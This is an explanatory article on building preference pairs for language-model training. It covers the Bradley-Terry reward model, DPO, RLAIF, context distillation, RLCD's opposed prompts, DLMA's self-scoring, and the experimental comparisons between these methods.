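# Contrastive prompting and best-versus-worst selection: how response pairs for preference training are built

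## Preference pairs and the training that uses them

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. Developers train language models on these pairs once the models can follow instructions, to make their answers more helpful, less harmful, or better at a task such as summarising. In the original method, people read both responses and pick the better one. Collecting these human labels is expensive, and *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual requirement at tens of thousands or more. Researchers have since found several ways to build pairs without a human comparison. Contrastive prompting generates the two responses from two prompts that push in opposite directions. Best-versus-worst selection samples many responses to one prompt, scores them all, and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

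Bai and colleagues give the example of a user who wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. One response recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. Another tells the user that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might bring legal trouble. If a labeller marks the warning as better because it is less harmful, the two form a preference pair, with the warning as the chosen response and the app recommendation as the rejected response. A labeller told to judge only helpfulness might well prefer the app recommendation. Bai and colleagues' group at the AI company Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately.

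### From comparisons to a reward

Why ask for a comparison and not a mark out of ten? People's scores are inconsistent, and the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives that as the reason for showing them two outputs and asking which is better. But training needs a number for each single response, and a comparison doesn't supply one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, bridges the gap. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the scores fix the probability of one response beating another:

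$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the wifi warning scores 2 and the app recommendation scores 1, the gap is 1 and the warning wins with a probability of about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

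The formula also implies that labellers will sometimes disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that its labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair had the same gap and the labellers chose independently, that rate would mean each labeller picked the higher-scored response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6.

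Nobody observes the hidden scores, so developers train a second model to estimate them. This reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the winner and the loser). The training loss is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the observed label, averaged over the dataset:

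$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

When the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. A tie adds 0.69, and scoring the preferred response 1 point lower adds 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred response's score relative to the other's, with the strongest push on pairs in the wrong order.

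How pairs are grouped during training matters for any method that draws several pairs from one pool of responses. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Keeping every pair from one prompt in the same training step fixed the overfitting.

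The last stage trains the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy: a distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically PPO (proximal policy optimization), shifts probability towards responses with high scores. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

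The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the model from before preference training. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is still accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. At $\beta = 0.05$, a response that the policy has made a hundred times as likely as it was under the reference model loses about 0.23 from its reward. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses $\beta = 0.05$ but lowers it to 0.0325 for larger reward models, on the grounds that a better reward model is harder to exploit.

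### Training the policy directly

This pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), involves several models and a good deal of sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the separate reward model is avoidable. For any reward $r$, the penalised objective has a known best policy:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

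In words, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that everything sums to one. The scaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can use the formula directly to build the policy. It does run backwards, though. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

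The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

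The loss is the same as before, except that the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ replaces the reward model's score. The implicit reward is positive when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one. The objective no longer has an explicit KL penalty, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model in the denominators still imposes the constraint implicitly.

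In DPO, a small $\beta$ lets the same pairs move the policy much further from where it started. At the start the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is 0 and every pair contributes 0.69 to the loss. Suppose training is to open a reward gap of 1 between the chosen and rejected responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, Rafailov and colleagues' default, the two log ratios must differ by 10, so the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow by a factor of about 22,000. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so over a hundred tokens this comes to a factor of about 1.1 each. With $\beta = 0.5$, their setting for summaries of Reddit posts, the log ratios need to differ by only 2, so the odds must grow by a factor of about 7.

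Each training step raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. A weight scales the step, and it is close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected response and close to 0 when it is much higher for the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline without this weight, and on Reddit posts the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when".

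The original DPO experiments are from 2023 and used models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by current standards. On the Reddit task, GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one, and DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%. In 2025, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* by Pan, Cai and colleagues still named DPO as one of the two leading approaches, alongside RLHF.

Neither loss accounts for how much better the chosen response is. Each dataset entry contains only a prompt, a winner and a loser, so the wifi pair, where one answer is plainly worse, is recorded the same way as two summaries that differ by a comma. In principle, repeated labels could recover the size of the difference. If many labellers compared the same two responses and split 73 to 27, the best-fitting gap would be 1. With only one label per pair, widening the gap always lowers the loss, however large it already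 is, and the gap is limited only by the length of training and the need to fit all the other pairs at the same time. The choice of pairs therefore strongly affects what the model learns. Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss using only the reference model, $\beta$ and the distributions of chosen and rejected responses.

### Two ways around human comparisons

Both losses work with pairs from any source. The most direct use of this is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which keeps the pipeline but has a language model judge the responses. Bai and colleagues introduced it in 2022. They sampled two responses from their assistant to each of a set of harmful prompts, then put the prompt and both responses into a multiple-choice question asking which response was best according to a principle such as being less harmful. The principles came from a short written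 list, the "constitution" of the paper's title. The judge model's answers became the harmlessness labels. They mixed these with human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning against it. Crowdworkers preferred the result to assistants trained on human harmlessness labels. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a group at Google later extended AI labelling to summarisation and helpfulness.

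*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the preferences in an AI-labelled dataset trace back only to the labeller, not to a sample of people. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) object in *RLCD* that both responses come from the same model and the same prompt, so they are often about equally good and hard for the judge to tell apart. However, an RLAIF judge can return a probability instead of a verdict, and Yang and colleagues trained their own RLAIF baseline on such probabilities.

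Context distillation works on the responses and involves no comparison at all. A model often behaves better with a good instruction in front of it, but the instruction takes up room in the context window (the limited stretch of text a model can process at once) and costs computation every time. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced a way to get the behaviour without the instruction. Its context $C$ was a set of fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The training fits a model $p_\theta$, which does not get the context, to the distribution that the original model $p_0$ produces with it:

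$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Distillation is different from fine-tuning on the text of $C$. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its context will continue with 64, while a model fine-tuned on those numbers learns that such lists occur and won't start its output with 64. On many of the 2021 evaluations, distillation did about as well as the prompt, though people who talked to both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

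Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, had a model produce an answer using instructions and a scratchpad for reasoning, then fine-tuned the same model to give that answer from the task alone. Yang and colleagues use a simpler baseline, which generates a response under a helpful instruction, deletes the instruction and fine-tunes the model on the response. For the wifi prompt, the baseline asks for a harmless answer and trains the model on the warning. The training data doesn't include the app recommendation, so the model gets no example of what to avoid.

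RLCD (Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation) combines the altered prompt from context distillation with the response pair from RLAIF. It generates one response under a prompt that encourages the desired attribute and another under a prompt that discourages it, then labels the first as better without using a judge.

### On-policy and off-policy responses

A response is on-policy if it was sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if it came from another model, another prompt or a person. A different prompt matters even when the weights are the same, because it changes the model's distribution over responses. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) therefore count RLCD's pairs as off-policy in *West-of-N*.

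The distinction matters for a reward model because the model scores the policy's own responses during reinforcement learning. If its training pairs looked nothing like those responses, its scores are unreliable. Even on-policy pairs become less representative as the policy changes during training, since the reward model stays fixed. Ouyang and colleagues collected some of their comparisons on later policies for a further round of training, although most came from the initial fine-tuned models.

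DPO has a similar problem when its training data comes from another model. Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure that samples both responses from the reference model, but in practice people reuse public datasets whose responses came from a different model. When that model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their own on the chosen responses so that the reference model would resemble the source of the data. It is less clear how much of the data should be on-policy. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that a mismatch between the data and the model hurts DPO more than PPO, as well as reports that relying too heavily on on-policy data makes training unstable.

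### What a method has to decide

Anyone building preference pairs without human comparisons must decide where the two responses come from, how to label them, and which pairs to keep. The responses can be two samples from one prompt, as in RLAIF, or they can come from opposed prompts, a larger pool, two models of unequal strength, or an edit of one response into another. A judge model or a reward model can label the responses, or the label can follow from how each one was produced, without judging them afterwards (a label by construction). Training can then use all the pairs or leave out the doubtful ones.

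West-of-N builds preference pairs in three separate steps. It samples a pool of responses from the policy, uses a model trained on existing preferences to pick the best and the worst, and optionally drops pairs with an uncertain label or with responses that the policy would rarely produce. RLCD and West-of-N both use their pairs to train a reward model, whereas most later methods use them for DPO.

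These decisions affect one another. Yang and colleagues describe RLCD as a trade-off. The two responses in an RLCD pair differ more than those in an RLAIF pair, so the labels should be correct more often. But fewer of the pairs are close calls, and a classifier normally learns most from close calls that are labelled correctly.

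## RLCD: two opposed prompts in place of a judge

Yang and colleagues designed RLCD in 2023 for developers who have no strong model to act as judge. One base model writes both responses in a pair, and a few words that the developers add to the prompt determine which response is labeled as preferred. RLCD changes only how the pairs are made, and the reward-model and PPO stages follow as usual.

### From one prompt to a labelled pair

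The procedure starts from a prompt $x$, which in the 2023 experiments is a conversation that stops where the assistant should reply next. The developers make two variants of it, the encouraging or positive prompt $x_+$ and the discouraging or negative prompt $x_-$. The base model $\pi_0$ then gives one response to each:

$$y_+ \sim \pi_0(y \mid x_+), \qquad y_- \sim \pi_0(y \mid x_-)$$

The dataset records $y_+$ as the chosen response and $y_-$ as the rejected one, both as replies to the original prompt $x$. It must omit the added words, because a reward model trained with them could predict the label from the prompt without learning anything about the responses.

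The changes to the prompt are small. A base model has had no training in following instructions and simply continues a text, so each conversation is laid out as a transcript, with the word "Assistant" and a colon in front of the assistant's turns. Yang and colleagues put a short description in parentheses between the word and the colon, and the model continues the transcript accordingly. These are some of the pairs they used:

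| Task | Positive prompt | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | (giving a helpful response) | (giving an unhelpful response) |
| Harmlessness | (harmless, helpful response) | (harmful, unhelpful response) |
| Harmlessness | (thoughtful response) | (thoughtless response) |
| Harmlessness | (simulating a very kind person) | (simulating a really evil person) |
| Story outlines | Here is a possible outline with some interesting twists and turns: | Here is a very generic outline: |

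RLCD uses one pair of prompts for helpfulness and sixteen pairs for harmlessness, with one of the sixteen picked at random for each conversation. The sixteen pairs correspond to the sixteen principles that Bai and colleagues gave their judge in *Constitutional AI*. For example, the pair with a "very kind person" and a "really evil person" corresponds to the principle of choosing the reply most like what Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi might say.

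When the conversation already contains assistant turns, RLCD gives them the opposite description from the turn to be generated. The positive helpfulness prompt marks the final turn as helpful and every earlier assistant turn as unhelpful, and the negative prompt does the reverse. Yang and colleagues did this to increase the contrast. A base model tends to continue in the style of the text so far, so labeling bad earlier replies "unhelpful" and the next one "helpful" probably makes the model less likely to imitate them.

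In one conversation from the harmlessness set, a user who has been asking how to ruin someone's reputation now wants to make a damaging claim about a person. Two ordinary samples from LLaMA-7B, the smaller of the two Meta models in the study, both go along with it, one suggesting a tweet and the other a vaguer insult. Acting as the RLAIF judge, LLaMA-7B still gave the second a 0.577 probability of being better, a firmer preference than it showed on most pairs. With RLCD's prompts, the same model produced one reply warning that the claim is probably false and could have serious consequences for the person's life, and another cheerfully encouraging the user to go ahead, so the label preferring the warning is plainly right.

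Some pairs come out worse. Asked how to vandalise a mailbox, the larger LLaMA-30B under the positive prompt replied that there were lots of ways it could help, though it wouldn't be specific. Under the negative prompt, it gave a garbled scolding about the user's "unethical, immoral, illegal desires". The model had probably copied words from the negative description instead of acting on them. RLCD still labels the scolding as the worse response, because it doesn't check the text after the model has written it.

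Skipping the judge saves some computation. A judge has to fit both responses and the conversation into its context window, which takes a lot of computation when the responses are long. Yang and colleagues expected RLCD to have an advantage on long outputs even with much better models.

The labels determine which responses the training rewards. If a developer swaps the two responses, the loss for a pair becomes $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_-) - r(x,y_+)\big)$, which is the original loss with every score negated. A reward model trained on the swapped data would give its highest scores to harmful replies, and PPO would then train the policy to produce them. The same is true of any preference dataset, but RLCD needs neither human labellers nor a judge model that might refuse the task. Yang and colleagues mention dual use as a general risk of methods for controlling language models.

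### Two rules for writing the prompts

Yang and colleagues say the positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the attribute, and the two prompts should otherwise look as similar as possible. The goal is for the two distributions of responses to differ greatly in the attribute and little in everything else.

The second rule matters because a reward model can't distinguish the intended difference between the responses from accidental ones. If the positive descriptions also called for a formal tone, the chosen responses would be more formal than the rejected ones across the whole dataset, and the reward model would learn to reward formality. With RLAIF, both responses come from the same prompt, so the prompt can't introduce such a difference, although the judge may have biases.

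Yang and colleagues recommend putting more effort into the second rule than the first, because they found the contrast easy to achieve. RLCD was sensitive to much smaller hints than RLAIF, so a few words in parentheses were enough. The researchers had to weaken some hints, and they removed many mentions of politeness because the policy was learning to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". They report no experiment that deliberately breaks the second rule, so their advice rests on reasoning and preliminary runs.

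The outline prompts follow the rule more loosely. In one negative prompt, the assistant calls the premise difficult and offers an outline on a slightly different topic, which makes the lead-in much longer than in the matching positive prompt. Yang and colleagues considered this acceptable because every outline prompt ends with "1.", so both responses start with the first item of a list.

The positive response $y_+$ only has to be better than its partner on the attribute and similar to it in style. Context distillation, by contrast, fine-tunes the model directly on $y_+$, so it passes on any flaws in that response.

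### The 2023 experiments

Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to be harmless, to be helpful, and to write story outlines. The harmlessness and helpfulness prompts came from Anthropic's training sets, with slightly over 40,000 conversations in each. The outlines were based on 40,000 premises from the internet. For each task they generated preference data once with LLaMA-7B and once with LLaMA-30B, but they trained only LLaMA-7B.

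They compared RLCD with the untrained model, with context distillation on the responses to the same positive prompts, and with their own version of RLAIF, since the code for the original wasn't public. The RLAIF judge was the same size as the generator and worked from instructions alone, without worked examples. To choose the number of PPO steps and the strength of the KL penalty for RLCD and RLAIF, they used each method's own reward model, so no stronger model influenced the training. GPT-4 then compared 1,000 pairs of outputs for each match-up, and human raters compared 200. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred RLCD:

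| RLCD against | Model generating the data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA-7B | 7B | 82.8 | 90.7 | 76.0 |
| RLAIF | 7B | 84.8 | 85.4 | 78.5 |
| Context distillation | 7B | 69.7 | 89.5 | 71.8 |
| Untrained LLaMA-7B | 30B | 78.9 | 81.3 | 55.7 |
| RLAIF | 30B | 60.3 | 47.8 | 35.9 |
| Context distillation | 30B | 64.5 | 74.9 | 62.2 |

With 7B data, RLCD beat RLAIF by about as much as it beat the untrained model, which suggests that RLAIF had improved the policy very little. GPT-4 also chose RLCD over RLAIF 71% of the time when judging the same harmlessness outputs for helpfulness, so the harmlessness gain didn't come from refusing everything.

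Human raters used an eight-point scale, which Yang and colleagues converted so that the two methods' scores add up to 9, with 4.5 as a tie. Against RLAIF with 7B data, RLCD scored 5.62 on harmlessness, 5.88 on helpfulness and 5.97 on outlines. These are clear leads, though smaller than one might expect from GPT-4's percentages. The raters scored RLCD and context distillation almost equally on harmlessness (4.51 to 4.49), while GPT-4 preferred RLCD 69.7% of the time.

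The 30B results are harder to interpret. GPT-4 chose RLAIF on helpfulness 52.2% of the time, effectively a tie given a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points over 1,000 comparisons. It chose RLAIF's outlines 64.1% of the time, which is far too large a preference to be sampling error, but human raters put RLCD slightly ahead on outlines (4.76) and level on helpfulness (4.51). GPT-4 and the raters also agreed least often on these two sets of comparisons, matching on 59% of individual outline comparisons and 63% of helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 may have been a poor judge of outlines, or 200 human ratings may have been too few to settle which method was better.

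The lead shrank partly because the judge improved, but RLCD itself also seems to have got worse. Its win rate against the untrained LLaMA-7B, the same opponent in both halves of the table, fell on all three tasks when the data came from the larger model, from 76.0% to 55.7% on outlines. Human scores for outlines also fell, from 6.02 to 5.03, although those for harmlessness rose slightly. Helpfulness scores followed a similar pattern on a separate reward model, which Yang and colleagues trained on human preferences purely for evaluation. RLAIF's average rose from 0.06 to 0.91 with the larger model, while RLCD's fell from 0.98 to 0.80.

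The better generator may have produced worse training data because Yang and colleagues used the same descriptions for both model sizes. They suggest that larger models may need weaker descriptions. A model that follows the descriptions more consistently would produce even fewer pairs of similar quality for the reward model to learn from. Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Which part of the method matters

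RLCD differs from RLAIF in several ways at once. It changes the prompts, the responses and the source of the labels, and its labels are binary where RLAIF's are probabilities. Yang and colleagues ran variants that change one or two of these at a time. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred standard RLCD to each variant, always with data from LLaMA-7B:

| RLCD against | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
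|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 84.8 | 85.4 | 78.5 |
| RLAIF with binary labels | 85.3 | 87.5 | 71.3 |
| RLAIF with both responses from the positive prompt | 81.2 | 89.9 | 81.0 |
| RLCD's responses, labelled by the RLAIF judge | 86.0 | 86.3 | 88.8 |

LLaMA-7B's verdicts were often close to 50-50, so the RLAIF reward model was trained on very weak preferences. Rounding each verdict to a win or loss fixes that, but it helped only slightly, and only on outlines. Sampling both RLAIF responses from the positive prompt didn't help, so RLCD's benefit doesn't come just from having better responses in the data.

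The last row is the most informative because it keeps RLCD's responses and changes only the labels. When the judge relabelled these pairs, the resulting policy lost to standard RLCD by at least as much as ordinary RLAIF did. The wider contrast may have made the judge's task easier, but not by enough to show in the final policy. LLaMA-7B could write a better and a worse response on request, yet it couldn't reliably identify which was which afterwards. This is the paper's best evidence that a weak model is better at producing a contrast than at judging one.

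At 30B, however, GPT-4 preferred the original labels to the judge's in 54.6% of harmlessness comparisons, but in only 47.3% of helpfulness comparisons and 36.4% of outline comparisons. The pairs are again identical, so the improvement on outlines must come from the labels. LLaMA-30B was good enough to correct some of the construction's wrong labels. Yang and colleagues suggest mixing the two kinds of label at this size.

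Giving the judge worked examples leads to a similar result. Yang and colleagues left these out of their main RLAIF baseline, but they also ran RLAIF on the harmlessness task with the examples Bai and colleagues had originally used. At 7B this made little difference, and GPT-4 still preferred RLCD on harmlessness 80.2% of the time. At 30B RLAIF won on harmlessness with 57.9%, and RLCD won on helpfulness with 56.9%. The RLAIF policy had largely collapsed onto one evasive answer. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, the model apologised and said it wasn't sure how to help. Yang and colleagues suspect this happened because the examples dealt only with harmlessness. RLCD had a similar problem when they limited its descriptions to harmlessness. It still beat every baseline on harmlessness, but its replies often had nothing to do with the conversation.

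Even a modest amount of human data makes the choice of method less important. When human-labelled pairs made up 20% of each dataset, RLCD's win rate over RLAIF at 7B fell to 68.9% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. A team that can collect several thousand human comparisons can expect a much smaller advantage from RLCD than the headline figures.

### Agreement with human preferences

Yang and colleagues also tested the reward models on their own, using 2,000 pairs with human labels from Anthropic's data. The figures show how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response that people preferred:

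| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, 7B data | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| RLCD, 7B data | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| RLAIF, 30B data | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| RLCD, 30B data | 55.9% | 66.7% |

On harmlessness, both RLAIF reward models did worse than chance. At 7B, reversing every verdict would give 64.4% agreement, well above RLCD's 52.4%. The judge's verdicts did reflect a real difference between the responses, but mostly favored the wrong one. Yang and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Some of the judge's principles also cover helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. And a small base model asked which reply is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful reply. With worked examples, agreement rose to 40.6% at 7B and 57.0% at 30B, in line with an earlier finding by Bai and colleagues that an AI judge of harmlessness needs both examples and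 well over 10 billion parameters.

A reward model's agreement with human labels was a poor guide to how well the final policy performed. RLCD's reward models agreed with human harmlessness labels only slightly more often than chance, but its policies were clearly less harmful than the untrained model. The RLAIF reward model at 7B agreed with people on harmlessness only 35.6% of the time, but the evaluation reward model, which was trained on human preferences, scored the resulting policy well above the untrained one (1.11 against 0.26). On helpfulness at 7B, a difference of less than four points in agreement accompanied an 85% win rate. One reason may be that the test pairs are ordinary responses, often close in quality, while PPO requires the reward model to be roughly right over a much wider range. Human labels also contain errors.

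### Comparisons with stronger models

LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B are weak by current standards, and Yang and colleagues noted that they hadn't tested larger models or DPO. Three later studies address some of these gaps, but their results don't agree.

The most recent is in *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which kept the reward model and PPO and ran the methods on the newer Gemma-1-2B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B. It included two kinds of RLAIF. One follows the Constitutional AI procedure that Yang and colleagues had used as a baseline. In the other, LLaMA-3.3-70B reasons step by step before giving a verdict and is given each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. GPT-4o compared each trained policy with its untrained version on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation.

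RLCD beat the Constitutional AI version in all nine combinations of model and task, which replicates the 2023 ranking on newer models. Against RLAIF with the more careful judge, it lost seven, tied one and won one, with differences of at most four percentage points. With LLaMA-3-8B, the untrained model's summaries lost to RLCD's 81% of the time and to those of the better RLAIF 85% of the time. Results also varied by one to four points between runs, so no single comparison is strong evidence, but seven losses out of nine suggest a real if modest disadvantage. Lin and colleagues' judge was also far larger than the smaller policies, and RLCD was designed to work without such help.

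Lin and colleagues attribute the loss of RLCD's lead to its pairs being too easy. Trouble following the descriptions doesn't explain it, because when they had GPT-4o check whether responses to a positive prompt were better than ordinary ones, the failure rate on harmlessness fell from 12.4% for the 2B model to 1.7% for the 32B model. Lin and colleagues' method uses RLCD pairs for the first quarter of the data, then pairs that match a prompted response with an ordinary one, and finally ordinary pairs labelled by the judge. With the same total number of pairs, it beat both RLCD and the better RLAIF on every model and task. Training from hard pairs to easy ones instead cut Gemma's harmlessness win rate from 92% to 82%. On this evidence, RLCD's pairs are more useful as a first stage than as the whole dataset.

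An earlier result, however, suggests that using a stronger model is not enough to remove RLCD's advantage. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) generated the data with PaLM 2-L, a large Google model much more capable than LLaMA-30B, and trained four small reward models on each method's data. RLCD's pairs produced more accurate reward models than RLAIF's in all twelve combinations of reward model and dataset, by roughly 2 to 11 percentage points. They also did slightly better than West-of-N's.

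Shen and colleagues explain the difference with a weighting argument. Training on synthetic pairs is equivalent to training on ordinary, correctly labelled pairs with a weight $w$ on each. For RLCD, as long as the label is right, the weight is proportional to

$$w = \frac{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x_+)\;\pi_0(y_- \mid x_-)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x)\;\pi_0(y_- \mid x)}$$

A pair that is a hundred times as likely under the opposed prompts as under the plain prompt gets a hundred times the weight. RLAIF samples from the plain prompt, so its weights stay near 1 when the judge is right but become enormous when the judge is wrong about a clear case. RLCD is better when its distortion of the responses does less damage than the judge's mistakes. The formula makes RLCD look somewhat better than it is, because a wrong label inflates RLCD's weight in the same way, and Shen and colleagues drop that term from their analysis.

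The results of Shen and colleagues and those of Lin and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. Shen and colleagues used a simpler judging procedure and measured how well reward models predict preference labels on held-out pairs. The 2023 experiments had already shown that this accuracy is a poor guide to the policy's quality. Lin and colleagues' two versions of RLAIF differ only in how the judge labels the pairs, and RLCD's ranking depends on which version it is compared with. The quality of the labelling seems to matter more than the size of the model.

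The third study leaves out the reward model. In *PopAlign*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated pairs with Yi-34B-Chat and used DPO to train Yi-6B-Chat. They scored every method by its win rate against their own, which combines several ways of building pairs. On helpfulness, RLCD reached 47.2%, ahead of the model before training (36.0%), RLAIF (34.5%) and context distillation (31.9%). On harmlessness, it came last at 35.9%, behind RLAIF (49.5%) and context distillation (43.4%). The model before training scored 48.4%, so RLCD apparently made it more harmful.

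Wang and colleagues' setup differed from the 2023 one in several ways, and they didn't separate the effects. Yi-6B-Chat had already been instruction-trained, so it had some harmlessness to lose. They also used a single contrast for both attributes, helpful and harmless against unhelpful and harmful, where Yang and colleagues had trained a separate policy for each task. And their prompts came from a general instruction dataset. A response to a request for a recipe or code has little room to be harmful, so the rejected responses would mostly be unhelpful, and a policy trained on them would mainly learn to comply. Wang and colleagues observe that the contrasts in their data were mainly about helpfulness.

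## Later methods that build the contrast with prompts

RLCD has no way to detect a pair in which the response labelled as better is actually worse. Later methods still use prompts to produce the contrast, but some check the label afterwards and others prompt for only one of the two responses. Several also train the policy directly with DPO.

### DLMA: scoring each pair with the same two prompts

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* that opposed prompts don't guarantee a correct label. Sampling is random and a weak model may misread its instructions, so the response to the positive prompt is sometimes the worse one. Their method, DLMA (Direct Large Model Alignment), generates pairs with RLCD's prompts, scores every pair, and trains the policy with a modified version of DPO.

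The score uses the two prompts a second time. The model that wrote the responses computes the probability of each response under both prompts:

$$R = \log \frac{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x_+)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x_-)} - \log \frac{\pi_0(y_- \mid x_+)}{\pi_0(y_- \mid x_-)}$$

Each fraction measures how much more likely a response is under the positive prompt than under the negative one. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I hate my teacher" and a reply that begins "That is". The next word "not" leads towards a safer reply and should be more likely under the positive prompt, while "good" should be more likely under the negative one. The score adds up these small differences over the whole response. Liu and colleagues derive the score as a difference in reward, assuming that a token that improves the response is always more likely under the positive prompt.

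The score then enters the DPO loss as an extra term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid x)} - \beta_1\, \mathrm{clamp}(R)\right)\right]$$

The clamp keeps $R$ between −40 and 40, and Liu and colleagues set $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta_1 = 0.2$. A higher score means the policy must separate the two responses further before the loss becomes small, whereas ordinary DPO does not account for how much better the chosen response is.

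If $y_+$ has a log probability of −60 under the positive prompt and −75 under the negative one, the difference is 15. If $y_-$ has −70 and −65, the difference is −5. The score is then 15 − (−5) = 20, and the extra term is 0.2 × 20 = 4. Before training, the implicit rewards are both 0, so the pair's loss is $-\log\sigma(-4)$, or about 4.02, compared with 0.69 under ordinary DPO. The loss falls to 0.69 only when the implicit reward for $y_+$ is 4 higher than the one for $y_-$.

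With a score of −20, the same pair would start with a loss of 0.02, and its initial gradient would be about 55 times smaller. DLMA therefore gives almost no weight to a pair that looks mislabelled, at least at the start of training, but it never reverses the label.

How good is the score at picking the better response? Liu and colleagues tested it on pairs generated by the model itself and on existing pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They compared it with the RLAIF approach of asking a model for a verdict in words. The table shows agreement with human labels:

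| Method | Model's own pairs | Dataset's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict in words, Llama 2 7B | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| Verdict in words, Llama 2 13B | 60.6% | 53.9% |
| Verdict in words, Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | 62.3% |
| DLMA score, Llama 2 7B | 79.4% | 51.0% |
| DLMA score, Llama 2 13B | 80.4% | 53.6% |

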